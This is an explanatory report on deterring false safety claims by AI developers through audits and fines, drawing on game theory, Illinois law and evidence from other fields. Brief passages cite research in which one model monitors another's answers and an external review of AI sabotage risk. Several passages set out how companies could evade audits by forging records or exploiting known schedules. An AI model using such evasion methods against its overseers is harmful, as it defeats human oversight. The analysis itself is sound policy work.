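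The paradox would also make a larger fine look more effective than it is. Out of 1,000 claims, 50 are false under either fine. With the smaller fine, inspectors check 125 claims, about six of them false, and expose five. With the larger fine, they check about 62 and expose two or three. A legislature that doubled the fine would see penalties fall by half and might conclude that lying had fallen by half too.

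In this game, only changes to the inspector's payoffs or detection rate reduce lying. If a check cost $1 million instead of $2 million, or if exposing a lie were worth $100 million instead of $50 million, the rate of lying would fall to 2.5%. Raising the detection rate to 100% would instead lower it to 4%. A larger gain for the developer would not change the rate of lying, because the inspector would check more often.

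### Is the paradox realistic?

The result depends on B staying the same when the fine rises. If the agency kept the fines it collected and cared about nothing else, B would equal F. Doubling the fine from $200 million to $400 million would then halve the rate of lying, from 1.25% to 0.625%. But an agency that keeps the fines also has a reason to pursue weak cases against honest developers.

*Governing AI Forgetting* (Lin, Ding and colleagues, 2026) models the auditing of companies that must remove people's data from a trained AI model on request, a process called machine unlearning. The company chooses how thoroughly to remove the data, and the auditor chooses how many tests to run. The auditor counts the fine as revenue, so for any given level of compliance it tests at least as much when the fine is larger. Larger fines improve compliance in this model, but by less and less. In simulations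 where one test cost one unit, most of the improvement came before the fine reached about two units. Each further step towards complete removal damages the AI model more than the last, so companies become less willing to take it, whatever the fine.

An inspector may also lose more from a wasted check than the money spent on it. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applies the inspection game to training AI models. One model answers questions and another decides whether to send each answer for closer review. The second model loses additional reward whenever it sends a good answer to review. For a safety inspector, the equivalent might be political damage from disrupting an honest developer. If each wasted check did $3 million of such damage, on top of the $2 million spent on it, the rate of lying at which checking becomes worthwhile would rise from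 5% to about 11.6%.

People may not play the game as the theory predicts. In laboratory experiments that Agarwal and colleagues summarise, inspectors checked less when punishments were higher, as predicted. But potential offenders also responded to the punishment itself, which they should not do in equilibrium. A company's lawyers may well respond to the fine too, since they can read its size in the statute but can only guess at the audit rate.

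Ishikawa and Fontanari reply differently, with a model in which citizens and inspectors copy others who did better instead of calculating their best choice. In a very large population, crime and inspection rise and fall in cycles, and the average crime rate is the same as in the mixed equilibrium. In a small population, chance eventually eliminates one behaviour or the other. In simulations with 1,000 citizens and 100 inspectors, crime almost always died out when penalties were very high. It also died out when penalties were barely larger than the gain from crime, and was most likely to take over when penalties were intermediate.

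This result only weakly supports large fines on AI developers. Crime disappears for good in the simulations because citizens only copy one another, and once no criminals remain, nobody can copy them. But a developer can think of skipping a test without seeing a competitor do it. The result for very scarce inspectors is more relevant, because there the penalty does not affect the outcome. If crime starts out rare, inspectors find too little to justify their costs and stop checking, and crime then takes over. A new audit programme could fail the same way if false claims are rare at first and the programme has to be justified by what it finds.

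### Committing to an audit rate

The paradox disappears if the auditor can commit to an audit rate before developers decide what to claim. Suppose it commits to checking 13% of claims. A lie then costs the developer an average of 0.13 × 0.8 × $200 million, or $20.8 million, which is more than the $20 million it gains. Every developer that would gain $20 million or less from lying therefore tells the truth. For every 100 claims, the auditor does 13 checks instead of 12.5 and spends an extra $1 million, and the number of false claims falls from five to zero.

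If the fine doubles, the auditor can halve its rate to 6.5% without causing any lies, or keep checking 13% of claims and deter lies worth up to $41.6 million. Das and colleagues prove more generally that a larger penalty never leaves an auditor that commits to an audit rate worse off, because it can cut that rate in proportion and save money, as in Becker's model.

Such a promise is hard to keep because, if it works, every developer tells the truth and the audits turn up no false claims. The auditor in Border and Sobel's model knows this in advance and would also have to pay a rebate after each audit, so it has two reasons to skip them. An agency that spends $26 million on 13 audits and finds no false claims is vulnerable to budget cuts. If developers expect the cuts, they will behave as they do in the inspection game.

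The commitment therefore has to be hard for the agency to reverse. A statute can fix how often audits happen, as in Illinois, which will require one every year from 2028. A legislature can also fund audits several years ahead, or pay auditors for each audit they complete, whatever they find. An annual audit that examined every claim would go far beyond what the example requires. If auditors checked every claim and caught 80% of the false ones, a fine of just over $25 million would deter the lie.

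Lin and colleagues compare an auditor that commits to a number of tests by announcing it with one that keeps the number secret. The auditor that announces always does better by its own standards. But if it cares enough about fine revenue and audit costs relative to compliance, it commits to fewer tests, and companies remove people's data less thoroughly than they would if the number were secret. This doesn't happen if the auditor gives more weight to compliance.

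In the same model, it may also be best for an auditor to test less when companies receive more deletion requests. Removing more data damages the AI model more, so companies do it less thoroughly, and poor removal is easier to detect. A safety auditor could reason the same way only if skipping more tests left more obvious traces. That might be true of a developer that ran half its tests, but not of one that forged a complete record.

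Lin and colleagues assume that the auditor knows how much each deletion harms the AI model and has the best possible test, and that someone else sets the fine. In their experiments with a 7,850-parameter model that recognises handwritten digits, announced audits raised the auditor's payoff by up to 2,549% compared with that of an auditor that ignored the company's reactions. That figure depends on the chosen costs and weights, and is a poor guide to what a safety regulator would gain.

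### Repeated partial audits

Even at an audit rate of 100%, an annual audit may cover only some of the procedures in a safety framework, which may contain dozens. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) gives an example in which an auditor checks 8 of 20 controls and finds 80% of the lapses in the controls it checks. The chance of catching a given lapse is 8/20 × 0.8, or 32%. The chance of missing it is 68% in one audit and 0.68³, or about 31%, in three successive audits, so the chance of catching it at least once in three audits is 69%.

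Over three audits, a fine of just over $29 million would deter a lie worth $20 million, compared with $62.5 million for a single audit. This assumes that the auditor picks eight controls at random for each audit, and that missing a lapse once doesn't make the auditor more likely to miss it again. The table shows how much the result depends on these assumptions.

| How the three audits work | Chance of catching the lapse |
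|---|---|
| Eight controls at random each time, with independent errors | 69% |
| Eight controls at random each time, but one lapse in five fools every audit | 63% |
| The same eight controls every time, with independent errors | 40% |
| A rotation that covers all 20 controls, with independent errors | 83% |

The second row is the most worrying for safety claims. A forged test record that deceives one auditor will probably deceive the next if both use the same method. The chance of catching a lapse then never rises above 80%, however many audits take place. Lin and colleagues likewise warn that their own assumption of independent tests may not hold, because tests of the same AI model may share errors and add less than they seem to.

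Darapaneni and colleagues argue that the detection rate matters more than the length of the audit cycle. If audits err independently, a perfect detection rate would raise the three-audit figure in their example to 78%, and a fourth audit would raise it to 79%, so the two changes have nearly the same effect. Their conclusion is much stronger if every audit misses the same lapses, because only a better method can find those.

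The lapse must also last long enough for more than one audit to catch it. If a developer fails to monitor its internal use of a model for three years, three audits can each discover the failure. If it skips one test in March, only the audit covering that March can catch it, unless later auditors return to old records. The chance of detecting a single skipped test may therefore be 32% rather than 69%.

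The rotation in the last row catches the most lapses, but only if the developer doesn't know the order. A developer that knew which controls were due for review could fix those and neglect the rest. *A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) simulated a firm that reported a figure in each of 12 rounds. When the firm knew which rounds the auditor would check, it reported accurately in those and exaggerated by five percentage points in the others, and the auditor found no discrepancy. When the auditor chose the rounds at random and kept them secret, the firm could no longer keep its exaggerations out of the audited rounds.

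A regulator can commit to an audit rate and still keep its targets secret. It can publish the rate, such as eight controls in every annual audit, and draw the eight at random only when the auditors arrive. Developers then know how likely a check is, which deters them, but not which controls will be checked.

The simulated firms could also escape detection by basing a report on less evidence, even when the auditor checked every round. Suppose a developer says its staff reviewed 55% of security alerts when the true figure is 50%. Burnat and Davidson's auditor allows for random error. With 1,000 records, the margin is about 3 percentage points, so the auditor catches the exaggeration. With 100 records, the margin is almost 10 points, and the same exaggeration passes. One of the audit policies they tested flags any report based on fewer than 500 records, whatever figure it gives.

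## Would an audit find a false claim about internal procedures?

The 80% detection rate in the running example is an assumption. Compulsory audits of AI developers have not begun anywhere in the United States, so nobody knows how often one would expose a false claim. The rate depends on which records, staff and systems the auditor can reach, whether the auditor has the skill to notice what is wrong, and whether the company could have written its records after the event.

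An audit can fail because of poor access alone. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency relied on an outside company to answer questions about the data behind its algorithm. When the state's auditors asked for that data, the agency did not provide it in a credible, complete and timely form, according to Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*.

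### Why some claims are easier to check

Suppose a developer says, "We ran the biological-weapons test on 3 March." A real test leaves traces in several places, such as the log of computing use, the file of the model's answers and the messages staff sent that day. If the test never took place, these traces are missing or forged. If an auditor checks all three places, and each check has a 60% chance of exposing a missing test, the auditor will catch the lie 1 − 0.4³, or about 94%, of the time. That assumes the checks fail independently. If one careful forger prepared all three records, so that the checks either all catch the lie or all miss it, the rate falls to 60%.

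Now suppose the developer says, "Nobody bypassed our monitoring last year." A single bypass makes this false, but the auditor has to find it in a year of activity. If staff used the model in 10,000 sessions and bypassed the monitoring in five, an auditor who reads 500 sessions at random has a 23% chance of reading at least one of the five. To reach 80%, the auditor would have to read about 2,750 sessions, or 8,000 if there had been only one bypass. Suppose auditors checked both claims every year, reading 500 sessions to check the one about monitoring, and every exposed lie led to a fine. Deterring a lie worth $20 million to the developer would then take a fine of about $21 million for the claim about the test and $88 million for the claim about monitoring.

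Even these figures hold only if the bypass appears in the log. Someone who switches off the monitoring may leave no entry. The auditor can then find the gap only by comparing the log with a separate record, such as the data centre's account of computing use.

A company can rewrite any record that it alone holds, but not a copy that it sent to someone else at the time. The summaries of internal risk assessments that developers must regularly send to state agencies can serve as such copies. Tamper-evident logs offer more protection. Each entry contains a code computed from the entries before it, so if someone later changes an entry, it no longer matches the codes that follow. An auditor can therefore detect later changes, but an entry may have been false from the start.

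An auditor's skill is harder to judge from outside. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full time for the specialised bodies that evaluate frontier AI. Kalkar and colleagues recommend borrowing proficiency tests from forensic science, where laboratories can slip simulated cases into an examiner's routine work. A regulator could test safety auditors in the same way, by planting false test records in practice files and counting how many the auditors found. The regulator could then estimate the detection rate directly, at least for the kinds of forgery it had thought of.

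### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four *AI Assurance Levels* (AALs), which indicate how much an auditor verified and how much they took on trust.

| Level | Time and access | What the auditor could expose | What could escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; queries to several versions of one system, some internal documents, interviews with key staff | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
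| AAL-2, moderate | Months; samples of test logs, records of decisions, interviews across departments | Sloppy practice, selective reporting of results, departures from policy in the areas sampled | Problems outside the sample; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; any system, document or relevant employee, plus continuous monitoring | Most concealment and corner-cutting; undisclosed major training runs | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself; collusion between several parties |
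| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, unannounced inspections, several independent teams | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Methods of evasion that nobody foresaw |

An AAL-1 auditor would mostly take the developer's word that the test of 3 March happened. An AAL-2 auditor would rerun a sample of the developer's tests and read the checklist that managers signed before the release. If the sample included the missing test and nobody had forged a result, the auditor would probably notice. An AAL-3 auditor could compare the claimed test with a full account of the developer's computing use, which would be much harder to falsify.

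The same audit can therefore detect honest errors and fraud at very different rates. Brundage and colleagues say that audits at the two lower levels can find honest errors but are less likely to find fraud. At AAL-2, d might be fairly high if a manager wrongly believed that a colleague had run the test, because the underlying records would be genuine, but close to zero if the manager had forged those records. The paper ranks the levels but doesn't give a percentage for any of them.

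Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. In January 2026, they thought AAL-1 was already achievable and AAL-2 could be ready by the middle of the year. They thought the two higher levels might follow in early 2027 and late 2027 if significant investment began soon.

Auditing practice at the end of 2025 fell well short of this. Most outside evaluators could only query a model, as any customer can, and a typical assessment was a one-off check of its capabilities. Brundage and colleagues count METR's review of an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by its models among the first AAL-1 audits. They knew of no explicit outside assessment of a frontier company's safety culture. Outsiders mainly tested output claims, and companies had made few process claims specific enough to verify.

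Access has since begun to widen. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to place independent evaluators inside their companies and give them "employee-like" privileges. Anthropic hired the consulting firm Accenture for this work. Such access could support an AAL-2 audit, but Kalkar and colleagues report disputes over what the evaluators may publish and find Anthropic's promise of "enough access to meaningfully evaluate risks" too vague.

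### What Illinois will require

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) will require every large frontier developer to hire an independent auditor each year, starting in 2028. A company that qualifies later has 90 days to start.

The auditor must check compliance with a whole section of the Act. That section imposes much the same duties as California's law does for safety frameworks, risk reports and summaries of internal use. The section also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about compliance with the framework, so the audit's scope includes false claims about internal procedures.

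The audit report must state whether the developer "substantially complied", describe any material deviations and assess its internal controls in detail. The auditor will have to decide whether one skipped test among dozens is material. The Act refers auditors to "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but according to Brundage and colleagues, there are no accepted criteria for frontier AI that are detailed enough yet. Until there are, one auditor might do little more than AAL-1 requires while another works at AAL-2, and both could report substantial compliance.

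The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee must not depend on the result. The auditor must have experience working with people who understand the safety of frontier models, but does not need a state licence. The lead auditor must sign the report. Brundage and colleagues say this requirement has improved results in financial auditing.

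The Act lets the auditor see all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of everything the developer published under the Act. But the developer may require the auditor to read documents on its premises, and may restrict note-taking and copying.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General. It may redact only trade secrets and details that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, and must describe and justify each kind of redaction as far as those concerns allow. But the developer makes the redactions itself, and officials who ask for the report also receive it "with redactions". The Act exempts unredacted copies held by officials from public records requests, so the Illinois General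 Assembly evidently expected the state to obtain some, perhaps during an investigation. The Act does not require the auditor to report a false claim directly to the state. If a redaction hides the detail that would have prompted the Attorney General to act, the audit will have found the false claim, but the probability of a sanction, s, will remain low.

### Six releases for every audit

Leading developers release a new model about every two months, according to a figure that Kalkar and colleagues cite, so a yearly audit would cover about six releases. If the auditor starts at the end of December and takes two months, and the developer publishes the report a month later, the average release it covers will be eight months old by then. The developer will have released about four newer models.

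A late fine can still deter false claims, because a developer that expects a fine next year has a reason to tell the truth now. But a late audit can't stop the release of an untested model, and it depends on old evidence. The Act requires developers to keep unredacted copies of the documents they publish, but it does not expressly require them to keep the raw test logs that would show whether those documents are true. If a company routinely deleted its logs after six months, the auditor would have little to check for half the year's releases.

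Annual audits are better suited to things that change slowly, such as who has the authority to delay a release, or whether anyone reads monitoring alerts. For everything else, Brundage and colleagues propose reviews triggered by a new model or a serious incident, and automated monitoring of settings that can change overnight. The FRONTIER AI Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July 2026, would require an assessment every six months. That would halve the number of releases each audit covers, but the auditor would still rely on the same kinds of records.

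### Paying to hide a lie

A developer that hires its own auditor knows when the audit will happen and can prepare for it. Heyes (1994) describes extensive anecdotal evidence that firms in the United States and elsewhere have made their activities harder for environmental inspectors to check. A company that can do this partly controls its chance of being caught, and a larger fine gives it more reason to lower that chance.

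*Avoidance, Screening and Optimum Enforcement* (Malik, 1990) studies offenders who can spend money to reduce their chance of being fined. That spending is a cost to society, and a larger fine causes more of it, so the best fine is not necessarily the largest possible one. This weakens Becker's case for very large fines, which treats a fine as almost costless to society.

Suppose an auditor checks 13% of claims and exposes 80% of the false ones it checks. A fine of just over $192 million then deters a lie worth $20 million. If the developer can spend $3 million on a consistent set of forged records, and the auditor then exposes only 40% of the false claims it checks, the lie costs $10 million in expected penalties and $3 million in forgery, so it is profitable again. The fine would have to rise to about $327 million to deter it. If another $5 million of forgery could lower the 40% to 10%,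 the fine would have to exceed $923 million. An auditor with independent copies of the records could make the forgery useless and bring the required fine back down to $192 million.

In this example, raising the fine alone makes hiding the lie more valuable. If the state doubles the fine and halves the number of audits, the forgery saves the developer exactly as much on average as before, because it only helps when an audit takes place. *Optimal Fines under Announced and Surprise Inspections* (Dechenaux and Samuel, 2016) explains that Eric Langlais found a similar offset in 2008, and that it can be strong enough to revive Becker's argument for the largest possible fine.

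Their own model separates surprise inspections from those the company knows about in advance. With surprise inspections, the largest possible fine is always best, even though companies can spend money on hiding. With announced inspections, such as the Illinois audits, a smaller fine may be better. But the Illinois fine of $1 million for a first violation is already too small to provoke much forgery, since lowering the detection rate from 80% to 40% would save a developer only $400,000 on average. A developer that feared lawsuits or the loss of customers would have a stronger motive to forge.

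As fines in Europe and the United States rose, members of price-fixing cartels reportedly went to greater lengths to hide their meetings. They used private email accounts and unregistered phones, kept secretaries out of the arrangements and met abroad, often in Switzerland. *When Tougher Antitrust Enforcement Leads to Higher Overcharge* (Jensen, Kvaløy and colleagues, 2013) models a cartel that responds to a higher fine by hiding better. The cartel may then also raise its prices further, because the authorities are less likely to find it.

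In the model, higher fines make offences worse only where cartel members can report one another in return for a lower fine, so the result does not carry over directly to a single developer that lies. The effect also depends on how the fine rises. Raising it equally for every offence can make offences worse, but raising it more steeply for more serious offences makes them milder. This is another reason to follow Stigler and make penalties rise with the size of the offence.

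### Auditors who need the client

An auditor may find a false claim and still leave it out of the report. If an auditor notices 80% of false claims but reports only half of those, the effective detection rate is 40%, so the fine needed for deterrence doubles.

Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid credit rating agencies to rate their securities. A bank that could not get the top rating from one agency would go to another, and investors relied on ratings that understated the risk. Kalkar and colleagues fear the same could happen if AI developers choose their own evaluators.

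Illinois's ban on fees that depend on the result removes only the most direct incentive for an auditor to overlook a false claim. An auditor that earns $1 million a year from a developer and hopes for four more years of work could lose $4 million by reporting a lie. If an oversight body re-examined one audit in 20 and always caught an auditor that had left out the lie, the fine would have to exceed $80 million to make honest reporting worthwhile. Few such auditors could pay that much.

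Other professions limit how much of an auditor's annual fees may come from one client, typically to 10% or 15%. Brundage and colleagues doubt that these limits would work for frontier AI because there are so few companies. To stay below 10%, an auditor that worked only for frontier developers would need more than ten clients paying equal fees. That is nearly every company that had published a safety framework by the end of 2025.

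Kalkar and colleagues propose to stop companies from choosing their auditors. Expert bodies called *independent verification organisations* would assess AI systems against set criteria. Developers would pay compulsory fees into a common fund, much as American drug companies have paid since 1992 for the government's review of their trials. A separately governed administrator would select an organisation for each assessment and pay it for completing agreed stages of work, whatever it found. A company could challenge the choice only by documenting a conflict of interest or a lack of qualifications.

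Evaluators would compete by submitting plans, and the administrator would discard technically inadequate ones before comparing prices. An oversight body would re-examine a random selection of completed assessments, as well as those that had the highest stakes or had drawn credible complaints. An evaluator whose work was seriously deficient would get no new assignments until the body had reviewed its status. Part of the fund would pay for repeat assessments, which neither the company nor the original evaluator could veto. Evaluators could not sell advice to the companies they assess.

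In the example above, this would remove the $4 million the auditor stood to lose by being honest. Evidence on such schemes is scarce, although pollution auditors in Gujarat, India, reported more truthfully when researchers assigned them at random and paid them from a central pool. A fund would do less about personal ties. Kalkar and colleagues note that many evaluators share friends, professional networks and ideas about AI risk with the staff of the companies they examine.

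Brundage and colleagues list insurers, regulators and business customers as other possible payers, but do not choose between them. Insurers have a financial reason to want accurate assessments only of losses they might have to cover, so they would care less about a false safety claim that was unlikely to lead to a payout.

No state has adopted a compulsory fund for AI audits. In September 2026, California passed a law that lets verification organisations apply for official recognition but does not require developers to use them. A companion law requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029. These laws could help developers find competent auditors, but they don't stop developers from choosing lenient ones.

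### Cost and confidentiality

Brundage and colleagues estimate, with very high uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. The two higher levels could cost several million dollars a year. These sums are small for a company above the Illinois threshold of $500 million in revenue, where $1 million is less than 0.2% of revenue. But they could discourage a start-up from releasing a product, which is a reason to exempt small companies. The shortage of qualified people is harder to overcome than the cost. The common fund would need more of these people, because most of the bodies that Kalkar and colleagues want to run and supervise it do not exist yet.

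A few deep audits may be a better use of money than many shallow ones for catching deliberate lies. Suppose an AAL-1 audit costs $500,000 and exposes 5% of lies, while an AAL-2 audit costs $1 million and exposes 40%. With $10 million, a regulator could do 20 AAL-1 audits or 10 AAL-2 audits. If 100 developers each made one claim, a liar's chance of exposure would be 1% with the AAL-1 audits and 4% with the AAL-2 audits.

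Developers also worry that auditors could leak trade secrets or the model itself, or carry knowledge to a competitor that uses the same auditor. Companies negotiating a merger solve this problem with isolated data rooms and separate teams that take no part in commercial decisions. The restrictions that Illinois allows serve the same purpose, but they can lower the detection rate. An auditor who may not copy a log can't compare it with next year's version to see whether someone has changed it, or give it to a second auditor to check.

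Kalkar and colleagues would have an outside arbiter settle disputes over access and would let auditors report "insufficient evidence", so that a company could not pass by withholding records. Brundage and colleagues would go further and have auditors draw an adverse conclusion when a company refuses access without a good reason, as under financial auditing standards.

Publication needs a similar compromise. Under the plan of Kalkar and colleagues, the company and the oversight body would receive the full report. A regulator or court would also receive it if the company had to correct something. The public would get a short statement of the result and its limits. They concede that nobody has established how much secrecy is right. Companies will resist giving access if there is too little, but they can suppress findings if there is too much. In Illinois, only the Attorney General can sue for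 the fine, so the Attorney General's access to the full report matters more for deterrence than the public's.

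## What have audits and fines achieved in other fields?

Economists have tested audits on factories, taxpayers and town halls, often by choosing at random whom to audit and comparing them with those not audited. These studies measure some quantities that are assumed in the running example, such as the share of false reports that an auditor exposes.

### Honest auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required many highly polluting factories to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor visits in three seasons, measures pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases, and reports to the state's pollution control board. The factory picks and pays the auditor, as AI developers will in Illinois. Factories and auditors said a report could cost as little as $200, which was too little to pay for the measurements.

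In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the board to test a different arrangement in an experiment with 473 small and medium-sized factories. About half, chosen at random, used the new system for two years. The researchers randomly assigned each of these factories an auditor and paid the auditor a flat fee of about $900 from a central fund. Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random fifth of the auditors' readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 50% more per audit than the least accurate quarter.

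The engineers also rechecked a sample of factories under the old system, whose auditors did not expect it. The table compares the two sets of readings for eight pollutants late in the second year. The last row is derived from the first two.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the legal limit, according to the engineers | 55.7% | 61.5% |
| Readings within the legal limit, according to the auditors | 84.5% | 66.9% |
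| Breaches the auditors reported, as a share of those the engineers found | 35% | 86% |

False reports of compliance fell by about 80%. If 13% of AI claims were audited, the same improvement among AI auditors would reduce the fine needed to deter a lie worth $20 million from about $440 million to about $179 million.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 73% of factories had airborne particle readings just below the limit, at 75% to 100% of it. The engineers found only 19% in that range. Auditors who made up passing readings apparently chose ones that would not attract attention. A regulator could look for similar clustering near the threshold wherever AI developers report scores against one.

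Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not come only from better auditors joining. The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so they could not tell which mattered most. Reported pollution jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation when the accuracy bonus began, but every auditor in the new system became eligible for it at the same time, so this is weaker evidence than the main result.

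Factories under the new system also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. A few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group account for part of that difference, which shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the researchers cap the most extreme readings. Almost all of the reduction came from the dirtiest factories. The share of readings within the limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could be due to chance.

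The board's penalties probably explain why. When its own inspectors found a factory slightly over the limit, the board threatened closure or cut off the power in fewer than 10% of cases, compared with more than 70% for factories at more than ten times the limit. Honest reports therefore changed behaviour mainly where a serious penalty was likely to follow.

Duflo and colleagues tentatively put the cost at $1,300 per factory and the benefit of cleaner air and water at $7,300. About 30% of the factories filed no audit report in a given year under either system. The experiment lasted only two years, and over a longer period the engineers might have started colluding with the auditors they were checking.

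### Why more inspections did little

*The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018), by the same four economists, describes an experiment with 960 Gujarati factories in which the board doubled its inspections of a randomly chosen group. The board had to allocate the extra visits at random instead of choosing where to send inspectors. The factories that received more visits complied only slightly more often than the others.

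The board already concentrated on the factories it suspected. Half of the factories received less than one inspection a year, while the ones it expected to be dirtiest might receive ten. The extra random visits mostly reached factories whose breaches were too small to bring a serious penalty. The researchers used the experiment to build a model of the board's choices. In the model's simulations, inspections the board targeted itself reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones.

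The two experiments raised different parts of the overall probability. Extra inspections raised the audit probability, but mostly for factories with a low sanction probability, so the product of the two stayed low. Better audits raised the detection rate for every factory in the new system, including those whose readings were bad enough for the board to shut them down once it could believe the reports.

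The second result is consistent with the case for random checks, because a regulator can visit suspicious firms more often and still keep the timing unpredictable. In Gujarat, the board's targeting beat random selection even though the board had poor information about which factories polluted most. The researchers conclude that better monitoring would reduce emissions further.

### Records kept by someone else

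*Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2010; published in *Econometrica* in 2011) reports an experiment with more than 40,000 Danish taxpayers. The tax authority thoroughly audited a random half and did not audit the rest. The next year, it sent warning letters to randomly chosen people in both groups. It told some that it would audit half of those who received the letter, and others that it would certainly audit them.

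*Unwilling or unable to cheat?* describes audits of Danish taxpayers. Employers, banks and other third parties had reported 95% of these taxpayers' income to the tax authority. The taxpayers hid only 0.3% of that income, but 37% of the rest. Overall, they hid about 2% of their income, and almost nine-tenths of what they hid was income that no third party had reported. The National Bureau of Economic Research's summary of the paper, *Evidence from a Tax Audit Experiment in Denmark*, attributes Denmark's low evasion more to third-party reporting than to moral reluctance to cheat.

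People who had been audited reported more of their own income the following year, as did those who received a letter. The letters had a larger effect when they stated a higher chance of an audit. This supports the basic deterrence model, but the stated chances of 50% and 100% were far higher than most taxpayers normally face, so the results are weak evidence about small changes in a low audit rate. Auditors could not find every hidden payment, especially in cash, so the true share that people hid of the income they had to report themselves was probably above 37%.

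In a 2015 study of Chilean companies, Dina Pomeranz found that letters threatening an audit raised tax payments mainly on sales to consumers, who keep no matching record for the tax authority. The letters had much less effect on sales between companies, where the buyer's records already exposed a false report.

An earlier experiment in Minnesota is less encouraging. Joel Slemrod, Marsha Blumenthal and Charles Christian reported in 2001 that low- and middle-income taxpayers declared more after the state warned them that it would examine their returns closely. High-income taxpayers who got the warning declared less than similar people who didn't. The researchers suggested that wealthy people with professional advisers treated the audit as a negotiation and started by declaring a low income.

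### Brazil's audit lotteries

In 2003, Brazil's federal government began choosing municipalities by public lottery and auditing how they had spent federal money. By early 2015 it had done 2,241 audits in 1,949 municipalities. For each audit, a team of 10 to 15 auditors spent a week or two examining accounts and checking whether, for example, a school that the mayor had paid for actually existed.

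*Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* (Avis, Ferraz and Finan, 2018) compares municipalities undergoing their first audit with ones that had been audited before, which was possible because the audit lottery drew some municipalities more than once. Those audited before had 8% less corruption, and an audit made later legal action 20% more likely. Both groups had the same chance of being drawn in the next lottery, so a higher actual risk of audit cannot explain the difference in corruption.

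Avis and colleagues explain this effect by mayors' beliefs about future audits. Mayors didn't know how often the government would hold audit lotteries, and being audited made them think another audit was more likely. News of audits elsewhere had a similar effect. In municipalities with local media, corruption fell by about 7.5% for each additional audited neighbouring municipality.

The researchers also estimated a model of mayors' decisions and used it to attribute 72% of the improvement to fear of legal consequences and much less to elections. In simulations, raising legal penalties by 10% would reduce corruption by about 9.8%. Raising the chance of an audit by 10% would reduce it by 14.6% among first-term mayors and 9.3% among those in their second and last term. For second-term mayors, the two policies have nearly equal effects, as Becker would have predicted. But these figures come from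 a model, and no experiment varied the punishments.

Avis and colleagues summarise three studies by other researchers that directly measured the effect of a higher audit risk. In 2009, Brazil's audit office told 120 municipalities that it would audit 30 of them within a year. This raised their audit risk by about 20 percentage points and reduced the share of purchases involving waste or corruption by about 20%. In Indonesian villages about to build infrastructure, the certainty of an audit cut the share of missing funds from 24% to 16%, so two-thirds of the losses continued. In Puerto Rico, audit reports published just before an election reduced corruption at first, but the improvement faded in later rounds. Politicians there could anticipate the audits, unlike those in Brazil.

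Studies disagree about whether the Brazilian lotteries reduced wrongdoing. In *How to reduce bureaucratic corruption?*, Ferrali and Kim studied officials below the mayor and found short-run improvement only in management practices, and only in highly corrupt municipalities, where it lasted four years. Avis and colleagues found less corruption but no less mismanagement. The difference suggests that the 8% figure depends on whose conduct researchers measure and how. Gonzales (2021) shows that politicians also responded strategically to the audits by changing public employment, which an auditor counting misspent funds could miss.

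### How much corporate fraud stays hidden

These experiments measure how audits change behaviour, but not how likely a company is to get away with fraud. Researchers normally see only the frauds that are exposed. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) estimates how many others go undetected by studying what happened after the collapse of Arthur Andersen.

Andersen audited about a fifth of large American public companies until 2001, when a scandal at its client Enron destroyed its reputation. Its other clients had to find new auditors, who had a strong reason to search the old accounts for problems. Journalists and investors who bet on falling share prices searched them too. The researchers counted frauds that began before the end of November 2001 and came to light by the end of 2003. Companies could not have anticipated the extra scrutiny when they started those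 frauds.

The reported figures imply that new scrutiny or ordinary audits exposed seven frauds among 353 former Andersen clients (1.98%) and 14 among 2,404 other large companies (0.58%). If both groups had committed fraud equally often, and the extra scrutiny exposed every fraud at Andersen's former clients, then normal scrutiny exposed 0.58 / 1.98, or 29%, of frauds. Three other measures of misconduct gave somewhat higher figures.

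| Type of misconduct | Cases in both groups | Estimated share exposed in normal times |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud exposed by auditors | 21 | 29% |
| Accounts corrected for more than clerical errors | 168 | 34% |
| Securities fraud alleged in shareholder lawsuits | 63 | 47% |
| Accounting cases brought by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | 59 | 52% |

The best estimate of the share of frauds that are exposed, which combines the first two measures, is 33%, with a 95% confidence interval from 24% to 45%. In an average year, about 3.4% of large companies were committing a securities fraud that was later exposed. Dividing 3.4% by 0.33 suggests that about 10% were committing securities fraud, whether or not it was ever exposed.

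The true share of frauds exposed in normal times is below 33% if the extra scrutiny missed some frauds at Andersen's former clients, and above 33% if Andersen had attracted more dishonest clients than other auditors. Dyck and colleagues compared Andersen's clients with other auditors' clients on eight measures for the years before the scandal and found no sign that Andersen's were worse. They also repeated their estimation for 2004 to 2006, when the extra scrutiny should have faded, and found no statistically significant difference between the two groups. For shareholder lawsuits, though, the ratio was still 0.63, and the sample was too small to show whether that was due to chance.

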